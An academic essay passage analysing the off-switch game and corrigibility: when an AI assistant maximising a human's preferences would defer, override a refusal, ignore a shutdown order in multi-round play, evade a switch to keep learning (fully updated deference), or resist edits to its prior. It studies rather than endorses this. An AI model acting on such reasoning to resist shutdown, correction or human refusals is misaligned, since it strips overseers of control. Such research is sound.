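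Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about free information, usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good. As Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, the philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on everything she knows to one based only on the jockey, if each is correct relative to its evidence. Good answered in a 1967 note, but Frank Ramsey and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had found similar arguments decades earlier.

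Suppose an agent can make a free observation with possible results $e$ before choosing among some acts $x$. Good proved that

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_x \mathbb{E}[U_x \mid e] \;\ge\; \max_x \mathbb{E}[U_x].$$

The left side is the expected utility of looking and then choosing, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. The left side can't be smaller because an agent that has looked can still do whatever it would have done without looking. It is larger unless the same act is best after every possible result.

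In the off-switch game, the observation is Harriet's decision and the acts are booking and not booking. After a yes, the machine's posterior for the value of booking runs from 0 to 60, with an average of 30, so the machine would choose to book. After a no, it runs from −40 to 0, with an average of −20, so the machine would choose not to book. This satisfies the condition from the previous section, that stopping must look at least as good as acting once the machine has taken the order to stop into account.

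That agreement allows a theorem about learning to support a conclusion about deference. Neth points out that the two differ, because an agent that learns can still choose any of its options afterwards, whereas an agent that defers gives up the option of booking after Harriet says no. The agent loses nothing by deferring if Harriet is rational, since it would never want to use that option, but it might lose something if she can be mistaken.

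Good's theorem also has several conditions listed by London and Mohseni (2025) in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, including that the information is free and that the agent's choice of act doesn't affect the probabilities of the states of the world. Neth adds that the agent must maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free evidence because it could be misleading. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic machine should allow for some chance of updating incorrectly. Neth argues that any such chance makes it rational to reject free information in some situation.

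These objections are fair against a general claim that machines will always want to learn, but they do little to weaken Theorem 1. If Harriet is rational and her decision takes effect automatically, waiting yields $U_a$ when that is positive and 0 when it is negative. Waiting is therefore at least as good as acting or switching off for every possible value of $U_a$, whatever their probabilities. Even a very cautious machine, or one that applies Bayes' rule badly, would wait. The theorem depends far more heavily on Harriet never making a mistake.

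### The price of uncertainty

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues test whether a designer should make a machine as uncertain as possible so that it is easier to switch off. They add to the game a designer who has to program the machine for a customer she hasn't met. She knows from market research how much customers in general value the action, and the machine will receive a noisy signal of what this customer wants. She can make the machine more uncertain by programming it to treat the signal as noisier than it is.

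In the simulations, the machine's incentive to defer rises with its uncertainty. But the machine provides the most value to the customer when its uncertainty matches what Bayes' rule would give with the correct noise level, and that value falls if the designer adds more uncertainty. The more actions the machine has to choose from, the more value the designer must give up to achieve the same incentive to defer.

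A machine that learns less from a person's hints can be more deferential but less useful. In an invented example, one hotel is worth 30 to Harriet and another is worth −10, and she has dropped a hint that is right 80% of the time. One machine treats the hint as 80% reliable and proposes the hotel it points to. Harriet accepts the good hotel and declines the bad one, and declining is worth 0, so the average result is 0.8 × 30 = 24. A second machine treats the hint as noise and proposes a hotel at random, for an average of 15. The first machine estimates that booking without asking would be worth 22, and the second estimates 10. The incentive to defer is the difference between asking and not asking, which is 2 for the first machine and 5 for the second. If there are ten hotels and only one is good, the first machine still averages 24, while the second falls to 3.

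Harriet's veto protects her from bad proposals but doesn't improve them. According to Remark 2 of the paper, designers should represent the machine's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. Designers therefore can't freely raise the machine's uncertainty to make it safer. The amount of uncertainty that serves the customer best depends on the evidence. As good evidence accumulates, that amount shrinks, and so does the machine's incentive to defer. A company that wants its assistant to be useful has a commercial reason to let both shrink.

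### Deference as a means

Every step in the derivation of Theorem 1 uses the machine's aim, which is for things to go well for Harriet. The machine waits because waiting has the highest expected value for her, and without that aim it would have no reason to rank the three moves. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise describes being switched off in the game as evidence that continuing was bad "by the agent's own lights".

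The aim must also be fixed. London and Mohseni note that theorems about the value of information assume that the agent's values are fixed and only the state of the world is unknown. The machine in the off-switch game meets this condition because its aim is *de dicto*, so its uncertainty is about Harriet's preferences, which count as part of the world.

London and Mohseni prove a separate theorem for agents who are unsure of their own values. They imagine an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. On reflection, the arborist realises that he mainly wants the seeds, and the baker realises that she mainly wants the rind, so they can share the orange and both be satisfied. Each gains by clarifying their own values, but the theorem gives the arborist no reason to let the baker decide for him. A machine that was unsure what to value might also gain from reflection, but it would need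 a further reason to give Harriet the last word. The assistance-game machine has that reason because its aim already refers to her.

The assistant's deference is therefore instrumental, like the coffee robot's self-protection. Both follow from a calculation about how to achieve an aim, and the assistant uses its own probabilities in that calculation. Of the four senses of "an objective of its own", Theorem 1 bears only on overriding. It shows that a machine of this kind won't override a rational human in a single round. It doesn't cover an engineer's attempt to edit the prior from which the machine computes $G$ and $L$.

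The payoff table gives deference no value in itself, since Harriet receives $U_a$ whether the machine asks her first or bypasses her. Real people often mind being bypassed, and a designer could include that in the reward. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that agents who care about respecting human preferences are unlikely to be indifferent between obeying an order and trying to evade it, even if everything that happens afterwards is the same. Such an agent would have a reason to wait for Harriet even when it would learn nothing from her answer. The machine in the off-switch game has no such reason, so it loses nothing by disabling the switch when $\Delta$ is zero.

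## When the machine thinks the human may be mistaken

Theorem 1 assumes that Harriet never blocks a good action and never lets a bad one through. Real people make both mistakes, some more often than others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and argue that the car should not offer its passenger an off switch. The car has little uncertainty about its task, which is to drive safely to the school, and a toddler could hardly work out what was wrong with the driving or how to respond. The argument depends on the passenger's limited reasoning, so it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

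### How much error the machine tolerates

For people who fall somewhere between the toddler and a flawless Harriet, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a noisily rational human, who usually picks the better option and errs more often when little is at stake. The probability that she lets the machine go ahead is

$$\pi(U_a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U_a/\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how error-prone she is. As $\beta$ approaches zero she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows her decisions approach coin tosses. With $\beta = 10$, she lets through a booking worth −10 about 27% of the time, but one worth −40 only about 2% of the time.

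If the machine's belief about $U_a$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Theorem 2 gives its incentive to defer:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U_a)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

The second term is the loss from handing over the decision. $C$ is the event that Harriet corrects the machine by doing the opposite of what it would have done without her. She switches it off if $\mu$ is positive, since it would have acted, and tells it to go ahead if $\mu$ is negative. If her corrections came at random, each would lose $|\mu|$ on average.

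The first term is what Harriet contributes because her decisions aren't random. The slope of her policy, $\pi'$, is how much more likely she is to allow an action when its value rises slightly. Averaged over the machine's beliefs, it measures how responsive she is to value. The term is this average times the variance, because her responsiveness helps only to the extent that the machine doesn't already know the value.

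The proof uses the fact that, for a normally distributed $U_a$ and a smooth function $f$, $\mathbb{E}[U_a f(U_a)] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[f(U_a)] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[f'(U_a)]$. Substituting $\pi$ for $f$ gives the value of waiting, and subtracting the larger of $\mu$ and 0 gives the theorem. The theorem's first term is therefore the covariance between Harriet's permission and the value of the booking, and it was 12 points in the hotel example.

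Suppose that a booking has an expected value of 10 and that Harriet's $\beta$ is also 10:

| Standard deviation of the machine's belief | Gain from her responsiveness | Cost of her corrections | Incentive to defer | Incentive if she never erred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.62 | 3.52 | 2.10 | 3.96 |
| 10 | 1.78 | 3.03 | −1.25 | 0.83 |

In the first row the machine asks Harriet, and in the second it books without asking. She makes decisions in exactly the same way in both rows, but loses her say in the second because the machine has become more confident. The toddler has no say either, for the more obvious reason that her choices are very noisy and the car is very confident. Any adult who sometimes errs will also lose her say if the machine becomes confident enough, even if her judgement hasn't declined.

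The theorem also implies that the machine switches itself off instead of asking if $\mu$ and the incentive to defer are both negative. If $\mu$ is zero, corrections carry no expected loss, so the machine waits for anyone who is at all responsive to value. Whatever $\mu$ is, the machine never has a positive incentive to wait for someone whose average responsiveness is zero or negative, and it gains little by waiting for someone who almost always gives the same answer.

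### Five numbers

Normally distributed beliefs and this error curve make calculation easier but are often unnatural. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) try to remove both assumptions. They treat a fallible human as a perfectly rational player whose goals are random. With some probability she maximises her real utility, and otherwise she maximises its negative, which means picking the worse option. Because she has only two options, every mistake is of this kind, so the model can represent any rate of error.

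The machine's decision then depends on five numbers. One is the probability $p$ that the action is good for Harriet. Two more are its average benefit $g$ when it is good and its average harm $\ell$ when it is bad. The others are her chances of judging correctly in each case, which leave a chance $\varepsilon_+$ that she refuses a good action and a chance $\varepsilon_-$ that she allows a bad one. Acting at once beats waiting if

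$$p\,\varepsilon_+\,g \;>\; (1-p)(1-\varepsilon_-)\,\ell.$$

The left side is the benefit her mistaken refusals would prevent, and the right side is the harm her correct refusals would prevent.

The formula is easy to use with beliefs of any shape, but it is less general than Wängberg and colleagues claim. It multiplies an average error rate by an average benefit, which is correct only if Harriet errs equally often whatever the stakes. Suppose that half of the good bookings are worth 10 to her and half are worth 80, and that she wrongly refuses one in five of the small ones and none of the large ones. Her mistakes lose her an average of 1 per good booking. The formula multiplies an error rate of 10% by an average benefit of 45 and gives a loss of 4.5. A machine that used it would be too quick to bypass a person who errs mostly when little is at stake.

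Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that nobody tries to minimise their own utility, and that the machine in this model never learns what the human wants. In their version, the human first sends the machine a set of choices she has made, and the machine infers her utilities from them before deciding whether to ask her. They prove that if she can err, deferring is never the best option for a machine with no uncertainty, but sometimes is for an uncertain one.

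Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 games, each with 30 noisy comparisons for the machine to learn from. A machine that kept only its single most probable utility function never deferred. They conclude that designers shouldn't estimate human utilities with models that give only point predictions, such as a standard neural network. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference to a fallible human, but the second row of the table above shows that it isn't sufficient.

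### Listening and booking anyway

Neth shows how few mistakes it takes to make a confident machine stop deferring. He returns to the machine that is 90% sure that the person wants the hotel, with possible values spread evenly from −10 to +90. Booking at once is worth 40, and waiting for a flawless Harriet is worth 40.5. Now suppose that her signal is misleading with probability $e$, whether or not she would like the hotel. Good hotels are worth 45 on average and bad ones −5, so waiting is worth

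$$0.9(1-e)\times 45 - 0.1e \times 5 = 40.5 - 41e.$$

This is below 40 if $e$ is more than about 1.2%, and the machine then books without asking.

The machine could also make the error, for example by mishearing Harriet's "no" as "yes" over a bad line. Harriet might also lie, deceive herself about what she wants, or give a misleading answer for strategic reasons. A better microphone would fix only the mishearing. Neth also doubts that designers could make the machine assume that people never mislead it. A machine needs an accurate picture of human psychology for many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, and companies are unlikely to deploy one that lacks it.

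The limit of 1.2% belongs to this example. Applying the same model of error to other ranges of the same width gives very different limits:

| Range of possible values | Machine's confidence that Harriet wants the hotel | Error rate above which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 60% | 30.8% |
| −25 to +75 | 75% | 10% |
| −10 to +90 | 90% | 1.2% |
| −1 to +99 | 99% | 0.01% |

Russell's original hotel assistant, in the first row, would still ask a person who was wrong 30% of the time. But Neth is right that for any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident machine stops deferring.

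Suppose the error rate is 2%. Deferring is now worth 39.68, slightly less than booking at once. But the machine could also ask Harriet, hear her answer and then decide for itself. She says "no" in 11.6% of cases. These consist of 1.8% in which she would like the hotel (0.9 × 0.02) and 9.8% in which she wouldn't (0.1 × 0.98). After a "no", the probability that she would like it is 1.8/11.6, or about 15.5%, and the expected value of booking is

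$$0.155 \times 45 - 0.845 \times 5 \approx 2.8.$$

The machine is about 84% sure that Harriet's refusal was correct, but it books the hotel anyway because it expects to lose little if she meant the refusal and to gain a lot if she didn't. It overrides her, in the sense defined earlier, even though it has no interests or aims independent of hers.

Acting at once and deferring differ only in the cases in which she says "no", so

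$$\mathbb{E}[U_a] - \mathbb{E}[\pi(U_a)\,U_a] = \Pr(\text{no})\;\mathbb{E}[U_a \mid \text{no}].$$

A machine that would act if left alone therefore stops deferring at the same error rate at which it would start to ignore a refusal. In the example, 0.116 times 2.8 is about 0.32, which is the difference between 40 and 39.68.

Good's theorem still holds here. Asking and then choosing freely is worth 40, the same as booking at once, because the machine books no matter what Harriet says. So it has no reason to avoid her answer or to obey it. Neth calls it "cold comfort" that such a machine would still listen to us.

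### Machines that would rather not ask

Neth argues separately that a machine might not value learning, because it might not meet the conditions of Good's theorem. Those conditions made no difference when Harriet was rational, but once she can err, the machine's attitude to risk can affect whether it asks her.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a theory on which an agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes. Under one such rule, the agent starts from the worst outcome and counts each possible improvement at the square of its probability. Say that a hotel would be worth either 10 or −10 to Harriet. The machine expects her to say "yes" 20% of the time, and expects three in four of those answers to be right. If it asks and follows her answer, it has a 15% chance of 10, a 5% chance of −10 and an 80% chance of 0. A machine that maximises expected utility values this at 1 and asks. The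 cautious machine values it at

$$-10 + 0.95^2 \times 10 + 0.15^2 \times 10 = -0.75$$

and prefers to do nothing, which is worth 0. Nor can it plan to hear her answer and ignore it. Once it had heard a "yes", the booking would be worth −10 + 0.75² × 20 = 1.25 by the same rule, so it would go ahead.

Doing nothing is harmless enough in this case. But if carrying on were safe and stopping were risky, the same calculation would lead the machine to carry on without asking.

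A designer might treat this as a malfunction and rule it out, but Campbell-Moore and Salow argue in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (2019) that avoiding evidence can even be commendable if Buchak's kind of caution is rational. Neth adds that many people are sensitive to risk and might want their machines to be too. Machines that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can also prefer not to learn.

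Neth argues, in *Rational Aversion to Information* and elsewhere, that a machine that thinks it might update incorrectly will refuse information in at least one situation, even if it maximises expected utility. More computing power would not remove the doubt entirely, because an advanced machine would presumably know that it is a physical system and that its updating could go wrong. This rules out a guarantee that machines will always accept information, but a machine with only a slight doubt might hardly ever encounter a situation in which it would refuse. Misleading answers are a more pressing problem, since people give them all the time.

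### A rational human who knows less

Harriet can also reason correctly and still refuse a good action, if the machine has seen something she hasn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies this by giving each player only part of the relevant information. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) calls this game the most general variant of the off-switch game.

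In their main example, Harriet wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has obtained some code for the job, which is either legacy code written for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
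|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Harriet knows whether she has software version 1.0 or 2.0, and the machine knows whether its code is legacy or modern, but neither knows what the other knows. The four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, modern code is worth −5 and 5 respectively, and not running the code is worth 0. If the machine always asks first, Harriet refuses when she has version 1.0, because running unknown code is worth −1 on average, and agrees when she has version 2.0, because it is worth 2. The average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the machine instead runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the best the pair can do. Always deferring is therefore not optimal, even though Harriet is perfectly rational.

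With legacy code, Harriet would refuse on version 1.0, where the code works, and agree on version 2.0, where it doesn't. She is reasoning correctly from what she knows, but she would be wrong both times, so a machine that has seen the code would do better to toss a coin than to defer to her. A machine that knows more than she does can therefore have the same reason to bypass her as it would if she were irrational.

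Garber and colleagues prove that if Harriet knows everything relevant that the machine knows, the machine can always defer without loss. She has this knowledge in the original off-switch game, where she also knows her own preferences. If instead the machine knows everything relevant that she knows, it can do equally well without ever deferring.

Giving Harriet more information can make the machine defer to her less often, even as the pair achieves more. In a variant of the game, her system may be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and some code works on 1.0 and 2.0 while other code works on 1.1 and 2.0. If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the machine's best policy is always to wait for her decision, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, the machine does best to run the first kind of code at once and ask only about the second, for an average of 4/3. Being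 asked then tells Harriet which kind of code it is, and since she knows her version, she can tell whether it will work.

Letting the machine and Harriet communicate can have the same effect. If the machine can tell Harriet everything it has seen, it can always defer to her without loss. But if it can send only a limited set of messages, Garber and colleagues show that there are games in which adding one message to the set changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. They constructed these games to prove that such effects are possible, and leave open how often anything similar happens in practice.

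### Overruling Harriet for her own good

If the machine's beliefs are accurate, Harriet is better off on average when it bypasses her in these cases. She gets 7/4 instead of 1 from the deleted files, and the toddler gets to school. At an error rate of 2%, booking without asking brings her 40 on average, compared with 39.68 if the machine always obeys. The case for bypassing her is also strongest when the machine is nearly sure what she wants, which is when asking is least useful. Neth considers the objection that a machine that might misread our preferences should not always defer to us, and grants that there is clearly a sense in which it acts rationally.

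He answers that this is reassuring only if the machine's prior is reasonable. Suppose the machine's prior has values running from −10 to +90, but for people like Harriet they really run from −90 to +10. With the same 2% error rate, the machine books without asking, and Harriet gets −40 on average. If it had obeyed her, she would have got −0.32. So obedience leaves her 0.32 worse off when the prior is right and 39.68 better off when it is backwards. A designer who thought there was even a 1% chance of such a mistake would want the machine to obey. The machine makes the opposite choice because it uses the wrong prior to assess Harriet's refusal.

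A defender could reply that the designer should build this doubt into the prior. If the machine itself gave a 1% probability to the reversed range, it would ask Harriet and accept her answer. But the designer would have to foresee that particular error, or one like it. The off-switch game was attractive because nobody knows how to write down a reward function that captures what people want, and a machine that always deferred would not need one. But if deference depends on the prior, the designer has to write down the correct prior over what people want, and Neth points out that this is presumably just as hard.

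Garber and colleagues also caution that a payoff function may not capture everything a person cares about, so a policy that maximises it may not be the one she would prefer overall. The machine's decision to bypass her could then be right by the standard of the game and still leave her worse off.

The stakes can be much higher than a hotel bill. Neth borrows an example from *Human Compatible* in which a plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. A machine that was confident enough in the plan, and unsure enough that it would read our answer correctly, would carry it out without asking. Neth argues that even if such cases were rare, one irreversible mistake could be catastrophic, and that nobody has given a good reason to expect them to be rare. How rare they are depends a lot on how confident machines become. An error rate of 2% is enough to make a machine that is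 90% sure stop deferring, but makes no difference to one that is 60% sure.

Neth ends with a dilemma for "provably beneficial" AI, Russell's name for his programme. Strong assumptions, such as perfect access to human preferences, allow proofs that a machine will defer, but real machines may not satisfy them. Weaker ones fit more machines but prove little. He allows that some set of assumptions in between might be "just right". Theorem 2 is a step in that direction, since it allows for human error and gives the exact conditions under which the machine will defer. But to use it as a guarantee, a designer would have to know how confident the machine will be in every decision it faces and how error-prone it will think the people around it are.

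## When the machine can keep learning or has nothing left to learn

The off-switch game ends after one decision, so a machine that lets Harriet switch it off gives up only one action. But a household assistant might work for her for twenty years. If she switches it off in the first week, she loses everything it could have done for her afterwards, including what it would have done better after learning her tastes. A machine that acts only to satisfy Harriet's preferences will treat that loss as a reason not to obey her.

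### Learning once and learning while acting

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (NeurIPS 2020) contrasts two ways of building a machine that learns what people want. In reward learning, the machine first collects human feedback and fits a reward function to it, then maximises that function. In an assistance game, a single policy governs both learning and acting, so the machine keeps learning while it acts and can plan around what it expects to learn later.

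Suppose Harriet is out until the evening and hasn't said whether she wants a vegetable bed or a wildflower meadow. A reward learner no longer asks questions after training, so it plants whichever its training favoured. An assistance-game machine can spend the day clearing the turf, which both gardens need, and ask her when she comes home. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2020), which Russell founded at Berkeley, lists this flow of information about preferences "from human to machine at runtime" as a key characteristic of its approach.

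*AssistanceZero* (2025) proposes assistance games as an alternative to training assistants on human ratings, and applies them to the building game Minecraft. In one episode, the assistant built the walls of a house one block too tall. The human player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the rest.

A reward learner has finished learning by the time it starts work. It averages over its remaining uncertainty and acts on the resulting estimate as if it were certain, so it has the same reason as the coffee robot to protect its power supply. The assistance-game machine is better at asking questions and taking hints, but the best policy in either design will tend to avoid shutdown. Continued learning can even strengthen this tendency, because a machine that predicts it will understand Harriet better next year also predicts it will be more useful to her then.

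*Revisiting the shutdown problem* states a general version of this as a theorem that builds on work by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. In the theorem, an agent can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. If the agent prefers the outcome it predicts with the button unpressed, it reliably prevents anyone from pressing it. If it prefers the outcome it predicts after shutdown, it presses the button itself. So an agent that thinks it can do more good by running will keep itself running, however selfless it is. The theorem covers only agents that don't mind tampering with the button in itself.

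### A game of a hundred rounds

In an extension of the off-switch game to many rounds, the prospect of further work changes how the machine responds to an order. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions. Harriet loses 1 each time the machine does $a$ and gains 1 each time it does $b$, but the machine doesn't know these payoffs. In each round, the machine can act, propose an action, do nothing, or switch itself off for good. Harriet can answer a proposal with "go ahead" or "off", and the machine decides whether to carry out the order.

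The machine proposes $a$, and Harriet says "off". If she is rational, $a$ must be worth zero or less to her. In a one-round game the machine would have nothing else to consider and would switch itself off. Here it has 99 rounds left and hasn't asked about $b$. If it thinks $b$ is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, then doing nothing now and proposing $b$ in the next round is worth 0.5 × 99 = 49.5 on average, compared with 0 for switching off. So it stays on, against her order, and it will do the same after every "off" as long as it has promising actions left to propose.

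The machine does no damage by waiting, but it has disobeyed. The game is partly at fault because it gives Harriet only one reply for both "don't do that" and "stop altogether". Adding a third reply, "wait", fixes this by letting her tell the machine to drop the proposal but stay on. A rational Harriet then says "wait" if some other action would be worth having, and "off" only if none would. When she says "off", the machine can infer that the remaining rounds are worth nothing to her, so it no longer has a reason to stay on.

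Harriet's task is harder under this repair than in the original game, because to choose between "wait" and "off" she has to judge everything the machine might do in the rest of the game. People are bad at evaluating long plans, so her error rate probably rises with the length of the plan, and a confident machine ignores orders that it thinks are likely enough to be mistakes. A designer could keep the questions easy by making the machine propose one small step at a time, but some steps are too small to judge. Harriet can easily say whether she minds the machine bending a piece of wire without knowing that the wire is for a paperclip factory.

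Small steps also mean a lot of questions. Suppose each action a household robot takes is worth 1 to Harriet with probability 98% and −1 with probability 2%. Asking her first gains 0.02 per step on average. If each question takes time and attention worth 0.05 to her, asking in all 100 rounds gains 2 and loses 5, so the robot does better to act without asking, even though Harriet never makes a mistake.

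Most people would agree with the robot, since an assistant that asked permission before lifting each cup would be useless. The robot also isn't overriding Harriet if it stops when she tells it to. But its own probability estimates determine which steps she hears about in advance. If the true probability for one kind of step is 20% and the robot estimates 2%, she will find out about it only after the robot has done it.

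### Fully updated deference

The machine in the hundred-round game can learn only by asking. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* considers a machine that can learn in other ways. The article sets out an objection to Russell's approach from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long worked on AI risk.

In its example, the machine gives a probability of one third to each of three utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$, and no outcome is close to the best for all three. It believes that people know which one is right, or at least act as if they do. The machine comes to favour $U_1$ and starts to act on it, but sees its programmers approach the shutdown button and concludes that $U_1$ is wrong. That leaves $U_2$ and $U_3$ with a probability of one half each. The machine can carry on with $U_1$, switch to $U_2$, switch to $U_3$, maximise the average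 of $U_2$ and $U_3$, or shut down and leave people to pursue what they want.

Let $u_\Delta$ be the outcome it would reach by maximising the average. Let $v_2$ and $v_3$ be the outcomes people would bring about without it if $U_2$ or $U_3$ respectively were right. Among these five options, the machine prefers shutdown if

$$0.5\,U_2(u_\Delta) + 0.5\,U_3(u_\Delta) \;<\; 0.5\,U_2(v_2) + 0.5\,U_3(v_3).$$

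Suppose Harriet wants either roses, vegetables or a meadow, and the machine was planting roses when she reached for the switch. The machine now assigns equal probability to vegetables and a meadow.

| Option | If she wants vegetables | If she wants a meadow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on planting roses | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Plant only vegetables | 90 | −20 | 35 |
| Plant only a meadow | −20 | 90 | 35 |
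| Plant half of each | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Switch off and leave the garden to Harriet | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Stay on, find out what she wants, then plant it | 90 | 90 | 90 |

If the last row is left out, the machine's best option without Harriet is to hedge, which is worth 40. Letting her take over is worth 60, so the machine defers to her even though she is a much worse gardener, because she knows which garden to plant. This result depends on the compromise being poor. If Harriet would be quite happy with half of each garden, making hedging worth 65, the machine would plant that instead of switching off. Hedging usually gets worse as the machine considers more possibilities, since ten incompatible gardens would each get a tenth of the plot. Broad uncertainty therefore favours deference, as Russell claims.

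The last row shows the option the article adds. The machine avoids being switched off, gathers evidence until it can learn no more, and then acts on what it has learned. It expects 90 from this, which is better than anything Harriet could do alone. Once it has fully updated, it has no further use for her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded this possibility for a machine with other sources of information.

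The machine can get its 90 only if three conditions hold. It must be able to avoid the switch. It must also be able to learn without letting Harriet decide, for instance by watching her or by reading the seed catalogues she has marked. Finally, the shutdown must be permanent, or at least long. If Harriet could switch the machine off on Monday, tell it what she wants and restart it on Tuesday, the machine would lose only a day by complying.

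The figure of 90 also depends on the machine reaching the right answer and on resistance having no downside. If the machine expects to identify the right garden with probability $q$ and otherwise plants the wrong one, staying on is worth $90q - 20(1-q)$. This exceeds 60 only if $q$ is above 8/11, or about 73%. And if being defied would be worse than a 30-point loss for Harriet, a machine whose reward function included this would switch off.

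Arbital explains why a designer can't remove the last row by making the machine believe it has no way to find out what Harriet wants. The machine defers because it expects Harriet to plant vegetables if she wants vegetables and a meadow if she wants a meadow. But if her behaviour differs between the two cases, the machine can learn from it, perhaps by watching her start planting. If her behaviour is the same in both cases, the machine gains nothing by leaving the garden to her.

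### Acting early on the final estimate

The machine in the last row resists before it has learned anything. It can't know in advance which garden it will settle on, because by Bayes' rule its present probability for each garden is the average of the probabilities it might have later:

$$P(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[P(\theta \mid E)]$$

where $E$ is all the evidence it could collect. If it could foresee being 99% sure of the meadow, it would be 99% sure already. But it can foresee that in either case it will rate its own gardening at 90 and Harriet's at 60. Since that conclusion will hold whatever the evidence turns out to be, the machine doesn't need the evidence to act on it.

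The Arbital article concludes that a sufficiently intelligent machine will be no easier or harder to correct, from the start, than one programmed with the final estimate. This is convincing about who should be in control, but the two machines differ in other ways. The machine that is still learning holds off planting and keeps asking questions, while the preprogrammed one would start digging at once.

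Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange between Russell and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky. Russell wrote that a machine that starts with a weak prior and converges gradually will choose cautious actions, ask permission and keep observing. He said it would simply maximise its average only if it could gain no further information. Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining uncertainty, which can happen well before it is certain. He added that the machine can foresee that point and "will act to defend itself now".

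Russell also tried to show that the off-switch theorem still covers the sixth option by treating "do nothing, keep observing" as one more action the machine could propose. He saw no problem with observing if it is guaranteed to be harmless. If it might be harmful, because the machine is using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks, the machine will ask about it as it would about any other action.

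This is close to the "wait" reply in the hundred-round game, and it works under the same condition. By the figures in the table, Harriet loses 30 points by switching the machine off, so she wouldn't do it if she knew the figures and never made mistakes. The machine therefore resists only when it calculates that Harriet is wrong, and whether it resists depends on how its confidence in that calculation compares with its doubts about her. Observing is harmless, but that is little reassurance if the machine observes only so that it can act later without her consent.

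### Editing the prior

The same reasoning gives a machine a motive for entrenchment, which means resisting changes to its prior or reward model. Suppose it sees Harriet spend hours weeding her vegetables and infers an 80% probability that she wants vegetables. It estimates the value of planting them at 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 20 = 68. An engineer who knows Harriet thinks she finds weeding a chore. He wants to change the machine's rule for interpreting behaviour so that the same hours of weeding imply only a 30% probability that she wants vegetables.

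After the edit, the machine would plant a meadow. Its current probabilities give the meadow an expected value of 0.2 × 90 − 0.8 × 20 = 2, so it expects the edit to leave Harriet 66 points worse off. The engineer's probabilities give a meadow 57 and vegetables 13, so he expects the edit to leave her 44 points better off. Both aim to do what is best for Harriet, and they disagree only about how to interpret her weeding.

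In general, let $x(e)$ be the act that the machine would choose after seeing evidence $e$ under its current rule, and $x'(e)$ the act it would choose after an edit. For every $e$,

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{x(e)} \mid e] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U_{x'(e)} \mid e],$$

where both expectations use the current rule. The inequality holds because $x(e)$ is by definition the act with the highest expectation under that rule. An edit can therefore never look better to the machine than leaving things as they are, and it looks worse if it would make the machine do something that it now considers a mistake.

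If the engineer knows something that the machine doesn't, the machine can treat the attempted edit as evidence, adjust its probabilities by its existing rule, and still refuse the edit. A designer could make the machine uncertain about the rule too, so that the engineer's remark about weeding would change how it interprets Harriet's behavior. That would help with this mistake, but the machine would then need a further rule for learning about rules, and it would have the same reason to protect that rule.

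A machine can therefore actively learn from Harriet and still resist any change to how it learns. It resembles the butler who obeyed every order but copied the old entries back into his notebook at night. The butler did this because he was attached to his notes, whereas the machine's only aim is to serve Harriet well.

To accept the edit, the machine would have to believe that its reasoning is flawed in a way that further reasoning can't fix, and that people would do better. The Arbital article compares this to a puzzle in decision theory called Death in Damascus. Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that you will die in the city you choose, whether you stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Even if you take the warning into account, your choice will turn out to be wrong. The article suggests that a machine might hold a similar belief about every conclusion except shutting down, but doesn't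 claim that any existing decision theory would make this work.

MIRI still held this position in 2025. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints material that MIRI wrote to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI regrets having called its topic the shutdown problem and would now prefer something like "preference-learning problem". It describes the aim as a machine that can take in one more yes-or-no answer from people as it forms its preferences. MIRI lists three ways this can go wrong: the machine might remove the mechanism that adjusts its preferences, manipulate people into giving answers that are easy to satisfy, or work out where its learning will end and then ignore people who are frantically signalling a mistake. MIRI held workshops on the problem with mathematicians and reports that nobody came up with a really good idea.

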